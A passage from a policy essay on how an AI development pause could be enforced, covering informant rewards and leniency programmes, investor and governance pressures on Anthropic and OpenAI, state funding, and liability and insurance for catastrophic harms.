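A company that reports second still faces the full criminal penalties, as do its executives. A 2004 law also spares the leniency recipient from triple damages if it helps the victims with their lawsuits, but the other companies get no such relief. In an investigation of American chicken producers, Tyson came forward early and received leniency, while Pilgrim's Pride pleaded guilty and paid $107 million, according to Pillsbury's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era*.

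### Measuring cartels that nobody has found

It is hard to tell how well leniency works, because authorities can count only the cartels they discover. A rise in discoveries may mean that the programme is helping to expose a larger share of cartels, or that more cartels exist.

The economist Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used timing to get around this. He built a model of how cartels form and collapse, then applied it to every set of criminal cartel charges over a 20-year period that included the department's 1993 reform of its leniency programme. Discoveries should jump soon after the reform if it helped to expose existing cartels, and later fall if it also deterred new ones, because there would be fewer left to find. The record fitted both predictions. However, his study covered only one reform in one country, and Brenner (2009) found no clear effect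 from the European Commission's first leniency programme, which began in 1996.

Leniency may also uncover fewer unknown cartels than the number of applications suggests. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015) estimate that 80–90% of applications to the Justice Department came after it had started investigating. Companies seem to confess mostly when they already expect trouble, so leniency may be less likely to expose a secret training run that nobody suspects.

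Laboratory experiments let researchers see every cartel, including those that would stay hidden in a real market. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had volunteers set prices as rival sellers over many rounds and let them form cartels. The experimenters varied the chance of detection, the size of the fine and what happened to a player who reported the cartel.

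Ordinary fines reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices they charged, because players reported partners who undercut them, even though this meant paying a fine themselves. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Players reported cartels systematically only when they were rewarded for it, and prices then fell to the competitive level. The results differed somewhat between Stockholm and Rome, so a scheme that works in one culture may not work as well in another. The volunteers also risked only a little money, not their careers as a real informant might.

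### What an insider gains by reporting

A short calculation shows why rewards can work where immunity fails. Suppose an executive gains b from a secret violation, and investigators have a chance p of catching her and imposing a fine F. Staying silent is then worth

b − pF.

If she reports first, she gives up b but gets immunity and a reward R, so she does better by reporting when

R > b − pF.

With b = 10, p = 0.2 and F = 30, silence is worth 10 − (0.2 × 30) = 4 to her. With immunity alone, R is zero, so reporting is worth nothing to her and she stays silent. Immunity only saves her from a fine that she would probably never have paid. Any reward above 4 makes reporting the better choice.

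She may also fear that somebody else will report first. Let s be the chance of this, and assume that such a report always leads to her punishment. Her chance of paying the fine then rises from p to s + (1 − s)p. If s is 10%, that chance is 28%, silence is worth 10 − 8.4 = 1.6, and a reward of 2 is enough to make reporting the better choice. If s is more than one in six, she expects to lose by staying silent, so immunity alone is enough.

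The fear can grow, because each person who becomes more willing to report gives the others a reason to report sooner. But if the insiders trust one another completely, s is zero and the authorities must again pay more than 4.

### Who could report a broken pause

A cartel has at least two guilty companies, each able to turn in the other, whereas a single company can break a pause. Its rivals would gladly report the breach but don't know about it, so any race to report has to be among the people and businesses connected to the company.

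Executives are likely to know the most about a breach and probably gain the most from a lead. They would value immunity only if they faced personal punishment, and no law currently threatens anyone with prison merely for breaking a pause. Leniency can therefore work only if there is a penalty to waive, and a legal mandate could create one.

An engineer who did nothing illegal doesn't need immunity. A reward would have to cover the salary, shares and future jobs that the engineer might lose. Daniel Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million of equity at risk when he left OpenAI, and a reward of 10% of the fine would match that only if the fine reached about $20 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so even a 30% share would bring only $300,000. The European Commission's fines could be large enough, since 3% of a $30 billion turnover is $900 million, but European law does not offer informants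 a share.

Cloud providers can see how much computing power a customer uses, and chip suppliers know how many chips it has ordered, but neither necessarily knows what the customer is training. They would also be reporting one of their largest customers, and some cloud providers own shares in AI developers. A legal duty to report, with a fine for silence, might motivate them more than a reward. Investors have a similar conflict, because they may notice unexplained spending but would lose money if their report proved true.

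Rewards could matter even if they made insiders only modestly more willing to talk. In the earlier example of 1,000 insiders, the chance of a leak within three months was about 22%, just short of the 25% needed for deterrence. If rewards doubled each person's chance of talking, the chance of a leak would rise to about 39%, enough to deter a breach if others believed the leak and acted in time.

### Programmes that pay informants

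The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs the largest of the American schemes relevant here. It pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records more than $60 million in awards to 48 people. A guilty insider can still receive an award, but the SEC may reduce it, as it did four times that year.

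The scheme has become less predictable. *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, from Whistleblower Network News, reports that advocates feared the refusals would discourage tips. Payments then resumed, and by August the SEC had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the same outlet. Such swings matter to an engineer deciding whether to risk a career, because the decision depends on the reward he or she expects.

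The SEC deals only with breaches of securities law. A developer that told investors it had paused while it secretly trained a model might fall under the scheme, but one that only broke a promise to its rivals would not.

In July 2025, the Justice Department and the US Postal Service began paying for reports of antitrust crimes. Informants can receive 15–30% of fines above $1 million. The crime must also harm the Postal Service's property or revenue, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Department of Justice Antitrust Division Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program*. This condition may be easier to meet than it sounds, since sending documents through the mail was enough in the first case to earn a reward (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

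That case concerned EBLOCK, a company that had rigged bids for used cars in an online auction. It paid a $3.28 million fine, and the informant received $1 million. A department official spoke of a "frenzy" of new reports in the programme's first eight months, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). It is too early to say how many will lead to convictions.

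Congress is considering a similar scheme for chip smuggling, which bears more directly on AI. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, open an investigation, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*.

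The rewards could be very large. Lawfare describes several smuggling cases from 2024 that each involved shipments worth more than $100 million. The bureau can fine a violator up to twice the value of a shipment, so an informant in a $100 million case could receive between $20 million and $60 million. Without such an incentive, reports can come late. Lawfare gives the example of the chip manufacturer TSMC, which told American authorities about a violation only after an outside firm, TechInsights, had alerted it. By then, millions of chips had reached China.

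The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May, according to Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). It then went to the House and does not appear to have become law by early December. Semafor reported that conservative groups pressed House leaders to include three other chip bills in the annual defence bill.

### False reports and distrust among safety staff

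Rewards attract useless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 fiscal year, and roughly 12,000 came from just two people. A false report about AI could do more damage than a false tip to the SEC if it made rivals abandon a pause. Competitors might file one deliberately. *Strategic leniency* (2020), which examines 42 European cartel cases, lists false reports against rivals among the ways companies might abuse leniency.

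The usual safeguard against false reports is to pay only after investigators have confirmed the report. The SEC also bars people who repeatedly file frivolous claims, as it did with five claimants in 2025. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to reward the first cartel member or manager who brings "hard information" about an undetected cartel. For a secret training run, hard information could be records of which chips ran which job, which an evaluator with access to the company's computers could check within days. These rules should stop most invented claims from earning money, but people can still make them, and somebody has to sort through the tips.

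Distrust is probably the more serious problem. Under a policy that the Justice Department announced in 1994, a guilty employee can seek leniency even if the company decides not to, according to *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program*. That gives a company and its employees a reason to be wary of each other. This wariness helps expose cartels, but safety teams depend on people admitting mistakes and sharing half-formed worries. People may say less if any colleague might be collecting evidence for a reward. Managers may also tell fewer people about sensitive work, which could offset the greater chance that each person will report a breach. Suppose rewards double each insider's chance of talking, but the company responds by cutting the number who know from 1,000 to 400. The chance of a leak within three months is then about 18%, down from 22% without rewards.

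Careful design would reduce the harm. A scheme could pay only for reports of deliberate, hidden breaches, so that nobody earned anything by exposing a colleague's honest mistake. It could also copy the SEC, which can pay more to people who first raise the problem inside their company and less to people who wait too long, as it did with eight awards in 2025. But staff who saw OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers may not want to report internally first, so a scheme should reward internal reporting without requiring it.

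### How leniency could end a pause

Leniency could also break up the pause. If a private agreement between competitors to slow down amounted to a criminal antitrust violation, any of them could report it and ask for immunity. *Strategic leniency* lists leaving a cartel among the ways a company can use leniency. A developer that wanted to resume training could therefore confess to the agreement instead of cheating in secret, and leave its rivals to deal with the prosecutors.

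In the earlier deterrence formula, confessing would reduce L (what a party loses by breaking the pause) to zero, and better detection could not make up for that.

The department's conditions limit the danger. It can't grant Type A leniency for an agreement that it has already heard about from another source, so companies that announce their pause face less risk than those that arrange one privately. A developer that clearly started the agreement could not get leniency either. An employee might still claim a reward for reporting the agreement, if prosecutors obtained a criminal fine and the case had the necessary link to the Postal Service. The same employee would get no reward for reporting that the company had broken the agreement. An antitrust exemption or a legal mandate would remove this problem.

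### What a rival government can offer

The Justice Department can promise a cartel member immunity because it is the authority that would otherwise prosecute her. The United States cannot offer the same protection to a Chinese engineer who reports a secret state data centre, because the engineer risks prison in China.

The engineer is also usually safe staying silent, but reporting is dangerous. Let d be the chance that the government catches the engineer for reporting, and C the loss if it does. The reward has to exceed b + dC. With b = 10, d = 0.1 and C = 1,000, it must exceed 110, compared with 4 for the executive. A larger reward can offset some of the danger, but reducing d may matter more, and that usually means getting the engineer and their family out of the country.

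Governments offer residency and money to informants. A 1949 American law allows the CIA to bring up to 100 people a year into the country as permanent residents, counting their immediate families. In May 2025 the agency published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to get in touch. The State Department offers up to $10 million for information about people who carry out cyberattacks on American critical infrastructure for foreign governments. China also pays informants, mainly to catch spies. In 2017 Beijing's city authorities offered residents between 10,000 and 500,000 yuan for reporting spies.

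Offers of asylum or payment can also tempt people to invent secrets. The Iraqi informant Curveball was seeking asylum in Germany when he began telling his false story. Such an offer from a rival government also looks like an attempt to recruit spies, so making one during negotiations may convince the other side that the agreement is a cover for espionage.

A neutral body, such as an international inspectorate, would be more credible, but it could provide little of what an informant needs. Although it might be able to pay a reward, it would have no territory on which to grant asylum, no police to protect anyone, and no power to cancel a sentence under another country's law. A treaty could oblige each government not to prosecute people who report breaches to the inspectorate, but a government already breaking the treaty would have little reason to respect that clause.

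Neutral countries have the territory and police to protect someone who reports a breach, but a great power can put pressure on them. After Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes in 2013, he asked more than 20 countries for asylum. Several Latin American governments offered it, but he could not reach them because the United States had cancelled his passport. He ended up in Russia, an American rival, which made it easier for his critics to call him a spy.

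States themselves can sometimes receive something like leniency. In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its secret nuclear programme, and it helped expose the Pakistani-led network that had supplied it. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions the next year. Like many cartel members, Libya confessed when it was already close to being caught. Two months earlier, the United States and its allies had intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. A country that had hosted or supplied part of a covert AI project might accept a similar deal. The country mainly responsible for the project probably would not, especially since NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011.

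The chip bill offers a more practical way to pay informants across borders. People who aren't American citizens could claim its rewards, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A warehouse worker in Malaysia could report chips on their way to a hidden Chinese data centre without working for a government or knowing any state secrets. But the reward would come out of a fine collected by Washington, so it would work best against suppliers and middlemen within reach of American law. It would do nothing to expose a project that used only Chinese chips.

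## Investors, spending and stock listings

Rewards for informants would make it riskier to break a pause, but keeping one costs money. In a company, investors bear much of that cost and may try to stop the pause.

Cash burn is how much more a company spends than its business brings in. A company's runway is how long its cash will last at that rate. For example, a company with $60 billion that burns $2 billion a month has a runway of 30 months. Fixed commitments are bills a company must pay even if it no longer needs what it ordered. For frontier developers, these are mostly for compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models.

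Investors in a frontier developer are paying mainly for profits they expect years from now. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026), and at about $1.5 trillion in November, which was roughly 22 times its latest quarterly sales, annualized. That valuation depends on rapid growth, so a pause could hurt investors long before the company ran short of cash.

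### Anthropic lists its shares and OpenAI waits

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). They opened 34% higher, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). A day later they closed at $88.91. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, says Anthropic kept about $117 billion, including money from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies.

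OpenAI chose not to list in 2026. Altman said in an interview on 11 September that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) also quotes him saying that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

Safety may not be the only reason for OpenAI's delayed listing. The New York Times reported in June, before the summer's hacks, that the company was leaning towards a delay. A top consideration then was the performance of SpaceX's shares, which had jumped after its listing and then quickly fallen. Still, a company that stays private has no daily share price while it decides whether to slow down.

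### What six months would cost

Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026, even after paying for equipment. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But $2 billion of that quarter's costs were non-cash accounting charges for matching employees' donations.

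Anthropic's future bills are much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). Another source counts $213.8 billion in commitments that carry conditions or termination rights (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026).

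Suppose Anthropic stopped training and releasing frontier models for six months from 1 October 2026. The estimate below rests on five assumptions:

- Existing models stay on sale, and revenue stays at the third-quarter level of $17 billion a quarter, or $34 billion in all.
- Half of the $70.7 billion falls due in those six months, and Anthropic pays all of it.
- Anthropic rents no other computing power and resells none of what it has.
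- Staff and everything else cost $4 billion a quarter, or $8 billion in all. This figure is a guess.
- Taxes, interest and new borrowing are zero.

Anthropic would then spend $43.4 billion and take in $34 billion, leaving a shortfall of $9.4 billion. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sales added $117 billion. The shortfall would use up less than 4% of the combined total.

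A longer freeze would be much harder to survive. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of the commitments fall before the end of 2030. If revenue stayed flat until then and other costs did not change, Anthropic would burn about $231 billion of its $264 billion. A lasting fall in revenue of around 12% would use up the rest. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can cut their use or leave with little notice, so such a fall could happen quickly.

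Assuming flat revenue is probably too pessimistic for a joint pause, because customers would have no newer model to switch to and more businesses would keep adopting the old ones. It may be too optimistic for a company pausing alone. Anthropic could also earn something by selling the large amount of computing capacity that a training pause would free. Kahn reports that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers.

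The lost growth would cost more than the extra cash burn. If sales would otherwise have grown by 20% a quarter, less than half the third-quarter rate, six months of flat sales would reduce revenue by about $11 billion. The delay to all later profits matters most to shareholders. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a six-month delay cuts the present value of those profits by 4.7%, or about $70 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion.

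That is a lot of money, but Anthropic's value moves by more than that for other reasons. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company set this range in early November, only weeks after some people had floated $2 trillion. The main danger to shareholders is that a pause lets a rival take Anthropic's customers for good, which the 4.7% doesn't include.

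OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so an estimate for it is rougher. Press reports in February said it expected about $30 billion of revenue and $25 billion of cash burn in 2026, which implies $55 billion of spending. In March, OpenAI said its revenue was about $2 billion a month. At that level of revenue and the planned average rate of spending, it would have burned $15.5 billion in six months, or about 13% of the $122 billion in funding it announced in March. Investors had yet to pay some of that funding. OpenAI has grown since, so these figures are out of date, but they suggest that it depends on new funding more than Anthropic does.

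Google does not depend on new investors. Its parent company, Alphabet, made about $132 billion of profit in 2025, mostly from advertising, so it could cover Anthropic's $9.4 billion with less than a month's profit. Google can therefore afford a pause more easily than its rivals. It also has the money to cheat on one, or to hold out until a weaker company gave up. Google would even earn money from Anthropic during a pause, because Anthropic has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud and would keep paying for capacity.

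### How investors could resist

Voting is the least promising way for Anthropic's outside investors to resist a pause. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly own a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, so they decide the other three. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they own (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Google's founders likewise hold just over half of Alphabet's votes.

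Investors can also sue, because directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act carefully and loyally for the company and its shareholders. American judges rarely second-guess an informed business decision, and a pause that prevents a disaster could well be good business. But an ordinary company cannot openly put its mission ahead of its shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a measure that Craigslist's founders had adopted to protect the site's community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder.

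Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which changes this duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This protects directors who choose to pause but doesn't require them to. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Before the listing, 2% of Anthropic would have been worth billions, so the $2 million threshold now lets many more investors sue, whether they think the company too cautious or too reckless.

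Listed companies also have to publish regular accounts and must not mislead investors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Rivals and regulators would very much want to know that about any developer.

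These rules make it harder to hide a pause, since employees who know about an important pause cannot lawfully trade on that knowledge before the company announces it. They also make a false promise to pause riskier, because investors could sue for fraud. But lawyers who fear such lawsuits may advise executives to promise less.

Investors who cannot outvote the founders can still refuse to provide more money. This matters most to a company that needs another funding round soon. Some promised money comes with conditions. Zinner describes an agreement under which the chip company AMD will buy up to $2.5 billion more of Anthropic's shares as the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips reach milestones. A pause that slowed deployment would delay those purchases.

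Employees are also investors, and at a private company they can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it, often alongside a funding round. A pause that spoiled the round would also take away their chance to sell. Each of Anthropic's co-founders holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which may weaken their financial incentive to avoid a pause, although the charities expecting the money would have an interest in the share price.

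Suppliers may have the most leverage over Anthropic. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the listing and Google 13.4%, both in shares without votes on general matters. But Zinner points out that suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. He adds that this isn't evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

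Amodei announced the six-week training delay and the halt to general releases 11 days after the shares began trading, which suggests that none of these channels amounts to a veto.

### What the trust and the foundation can block

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can remove the directors it elects, so it could in principle install a majority that would order a pause or dismiss a chief executive who refused one. It can't stop customers from leaving or suppliers from demanding payment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its four current trustees are a health charity's chief executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

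The founders' special share expires once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days. Public shareholders would then choose three directors, but the trust would keep its four.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. OpenAI adopted this arrangement and became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Foundation's safety committee can demand safeguards and halt a model's release, and the directors may not consider shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions. On paper, these rules protect safety more strongly than Anthropic's duty to balance interests.

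But OpenAI could use an unreleased model for its own research unless the directors separately ordered it to stop. Almost the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so the Foundation had little independence from the company it was supposed to check.

### The test of November 2023

At OpenAI, legal control has differed greatly from practical control. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which had full authority over the company, dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board.

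Within three days, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which the crisis had put in doubt. Altman returned on the fifth day, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

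The board lost because staff could move to a company with the money and computers to employ them, not because of a shareholder vote or a lawsuit. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if it forced a pause that the staff opposed.

However, a law firm's review later concluded that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Employees backed a popular chief executive after the board had barely explained its decision. In 2026 more than 1,000 people at frontier companies asked for tools to slow AI down, so a board that ordered a pause and gave a clear reason might have the support of much of its staff.

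### Why investors might want a joint pause

A pause may suit investors better if every leading developer stops at once, because each can spend less without losing customers to a rival. Competition also forces prices down. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. A joint pause might weaken this price competition, which would please investors but worry antitrust lawyers.

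Shareholders would also benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that AI causes a disaster that makes their shares worthless, and that a six-month delay would cost them 4.7% of the shares' value. A shareholder who cared only about money would still gain from the pause if it reduced the chance of disaster below about 5.6%. That is a big reduction to expect from six months of research, but an investor who also values their own survival should accept a smaller one. Berkowitz suggests that investors may make historic gains either way, though slightly smaller ones with a delay.

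Tully found that 70% of Anthropic's main computing deals by value are non-cancellable, so the savings would take time and come mostly from contracts the company hadn't yet signed. They would also mean lost sales for its suppliers. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, might therefore lose more as sellers of computing power than they gained as owners. Pension funds that own shares in both AI developers and chip makers would have a similar conflict.

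There is little direct evidence of what investors want. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that public benefit status could lead some of them to discount the shares. Yet Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), two months after its chief executive called for a slower pace. That call evidently didn't stop investors from buying, but they may not have expected him to slow down much. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that most pacing must be industry-wide, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. People who bought shares on that basis expected Anthropic to keep developing AI quickly.

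### How states pay for a race

A government can fund AI through taxes and borrowing, so it doesn't depend on customers and can keep spending through a period in which a private company would run out of money. The United States federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, and Anthropic's $70.7 billion of bills for the coming year would be about 1% of that. In 2024, China set up a state fund for its chip industry with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

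Armed forces also want AI for reasons unrelated to profit. A general who expects a rival to have better AI will ask for more of it, even if no civilian would pay for it. Military demand can also work against restraint inside companies. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude. A federal court ruled in August that the declaration was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

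Public spending is limited too. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, during the race to the moon, and had fallen below 2% by 1970. The Vietnam War and social programmes competed for the money, and NASA cancelled its last three planned moon landings. The cuts came too slowly to stop the race, since American astronauts had already landed in 1969. Governments without competitive elections also face budget pressure. Mikhail Gorbachev sought arms agreements in the 1980s partly because military spending was depriving the rest of the Soviet economy of resources.

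Leaders also have to consider whether they can stay in office. A president who paused AI development could be accused of letting a rival state get ahead. John F. Kennedy made that charge about Soviet missiles in the American presidential campaign of 1960. The United States was in fact ahead, but the government could not easily answer him without revealing secret intelligence. Voters can also favour restrictions. Berkowitz reports that data centres are unpopular and that members of Congress saw a chance to win votes by cracking down on AI before the 2026 elections.

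But voters can only object to spending they know about. The American atomic bomb project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, and most members of Congress approved the money without knowing what it was for.

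## Limited liability and harms larger than a company can pay for

Shareholders bear much of the cost of a pause but only part of the cost of a disaster. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only the money they put into it. If a developer's AI caused $2 trillion of damage, the victims could claim everything the developer owned, but not the shareholders' houses or savings. A parent company usually has the same protection from its subsidiary's debts, so it can keep dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. Judges can ignore this separation and make the parent pay, but they rarely do.

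Few people would buy shares in a company if its mistakes could ruin them, so limited liability helps companies raise money. It also leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any losses the company cannot pay for.

### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Such a party may take too little care, and may also take up an activity too dangerous to be worthwhile. For example, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

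A company with assets A that may cause harm H therefore weighs only the smaller of the two. If a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of harm by Δp, society gains from it when Δp × H > c. The company gains only when

Δp × min(A, H) > c.

Suppose the harm, H, is $2 trillion, the company's assets, A, are $500 billion, and a $10 billion precaution cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 1%. Society's expected loss falls by 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, so the precaution is worth twice its cost. The company's expected loss falls by only 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so it skips the precaution. It would need assets of more than $1 trillion for the precaution to be worth the cost. The law professor Gabriel Weil pointed out in an essay for Noema that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care if the harm grows larger.

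A company's assets also limit the penalty for breaking a restraint agreement. If a company worth $500 billion could gain another $500 billion by defecting, the chance of catching it in time must exceed 50% to deter it, however large a fine the law allows.

In a race, a company also gains from moving first. Suppose the precaution takes three months, and the delay lowers the company's chance of winning a $300 billion market by ten percentage points. That adds $30 billion to the precaution's cost, bringing it to $40 billion. Even a company rich enough to pay the full $2 trillion would save only $20 billion, so it too would skip the precaution. Most of the $30 billion isn't a loss to society, because a rival would probably win the market instead. If every developer agreed to take the precaution, none would fall behind, and the cost would drop back to $10 billion. The precaution would then be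 worthwhile for the rich company, but still not for the company with $500 billion. Making it worthwhile for both would require a restraint agreement as well as liability that covers the full $2 trillion.

### Losses that the formula leaves out

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that the harm a lawsuit does to a company's reputation often deters the company more than having to pay damages. The same limit still applies to shareholders, who can't lose more than the company is worth even if its reputation is ruined. Reputational harm matters more to managers, who could lose their careers or, if they broke the criminal law, go to prison.

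High valuations also give owners more to lose. At November's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the precaution in the example would save Anthropic $15 billion, and the company should pay for it if there were no race. The judgment-proof problem is therefore worse for a small developer than for the leaders. But a company valued for its expected growth also has more to lose by falling behind. After a disaster, victims could not collect $1.5 trillion from Anthropic, because its share price would collapse. Some shareholders, such as a pension fund that owns part of every large company, would also bear some of the $2 trillion through their other holdings.

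Limited liability does not protect the people who made the decision from the largest harms, which would kill them too. However, an executive who considers a 1% chance of killing everyone may treat it only as a 1% chance of dying. People accept risks of that size for much smaller rewards. About 1% of climbers who attempt Mount Everest die there, and hundreds still try every year. Executives may also believe that a rival would be more dangerous, and that stopping would therefore raise their own risk.

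### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell showed that negligence can deter a judgment-proof company better than strict liability does. In the example, strict liability makes the precaution worth $5 billion to the company. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution escapes liability, so it saves 2% of $500 billion, or $10 billion, just enough to cover the precaution's cost. This assumes that a court would recognise the right precaution and that the victims could prove the company hadn't taken it.

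Ramakrishnan favours negligence partly for this reason. Weil favours strict liability because he thinks courts applying negligence law ask how carefully a developer built a model, and do not treat leaving it unbuilt as a reasonable precaution. If he is right, a developer would not be negligent merely for carrying on while its rivals paused. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have already held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. That seems a good answer for a model on sale, but it's less clear that courts would extend that reasoning to training or internal research.

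Both kinds of liability can discourage developers from looking for danger. Ramakrishnan warns that victims may be able to use a developer's own tests as evidence that the developer knew of a risk. A developer might therefore prefer not to run a test, which would weaken any pause that begins when a model fails one. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or independent experts must also check developers before harm occurs.

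### Insurance, punitive damages and prison

One remedy is to make developers insure against the whole harm. In the example, a fair premium would be 2% of $2 trillion, or $40 billion. The precaution would halve it, so the company would spend $10 billion to save $20 billion. But this works only if the insurer can see whether the company took the precaution. If the insurer can't, the premium stays the same and the precaution saves the company nothing, whereas without insurance it would have saved $5 billion. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again concluded that compulsory cover tends to weaken the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe that care. AI insurers would need inspectors, perhaps the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has begun to let in.

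Weil would require developers to have insurance before training a model and before deploying it, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. If no insurer offered an affordable policy, the developer could not go ahead. That would amount to a pause without any agreement between rivals. But American property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion of capital, so they could not pay for a $2 trillion disaster either.

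Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages for harms that nobody can insure. A court would add these to the victims' compensation after a near miss, a smaller accident of a kind that could have become a catastrophe. Suppose one type of failure has a 10% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $2 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $2 billion a year. To make the company pay that cost in advance, a court would have to add $20 billion to each $100 million case.

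American courts could not easily do this. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and here they are 200 times as large. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of his paper, explains that courts also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. He thinks legislation is the more likely route.

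The break-ins of summer 2026 are the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. Developers disclosed most of them voluntarily, but they might keep quiet if each disclosure could cost them $20 billion. In the discussion below the summary, Weil accepts that companies might eliminate small accidents without doing much about large ones, and that his scheme would work poorly if developers expected few warnings before a catastrophe.

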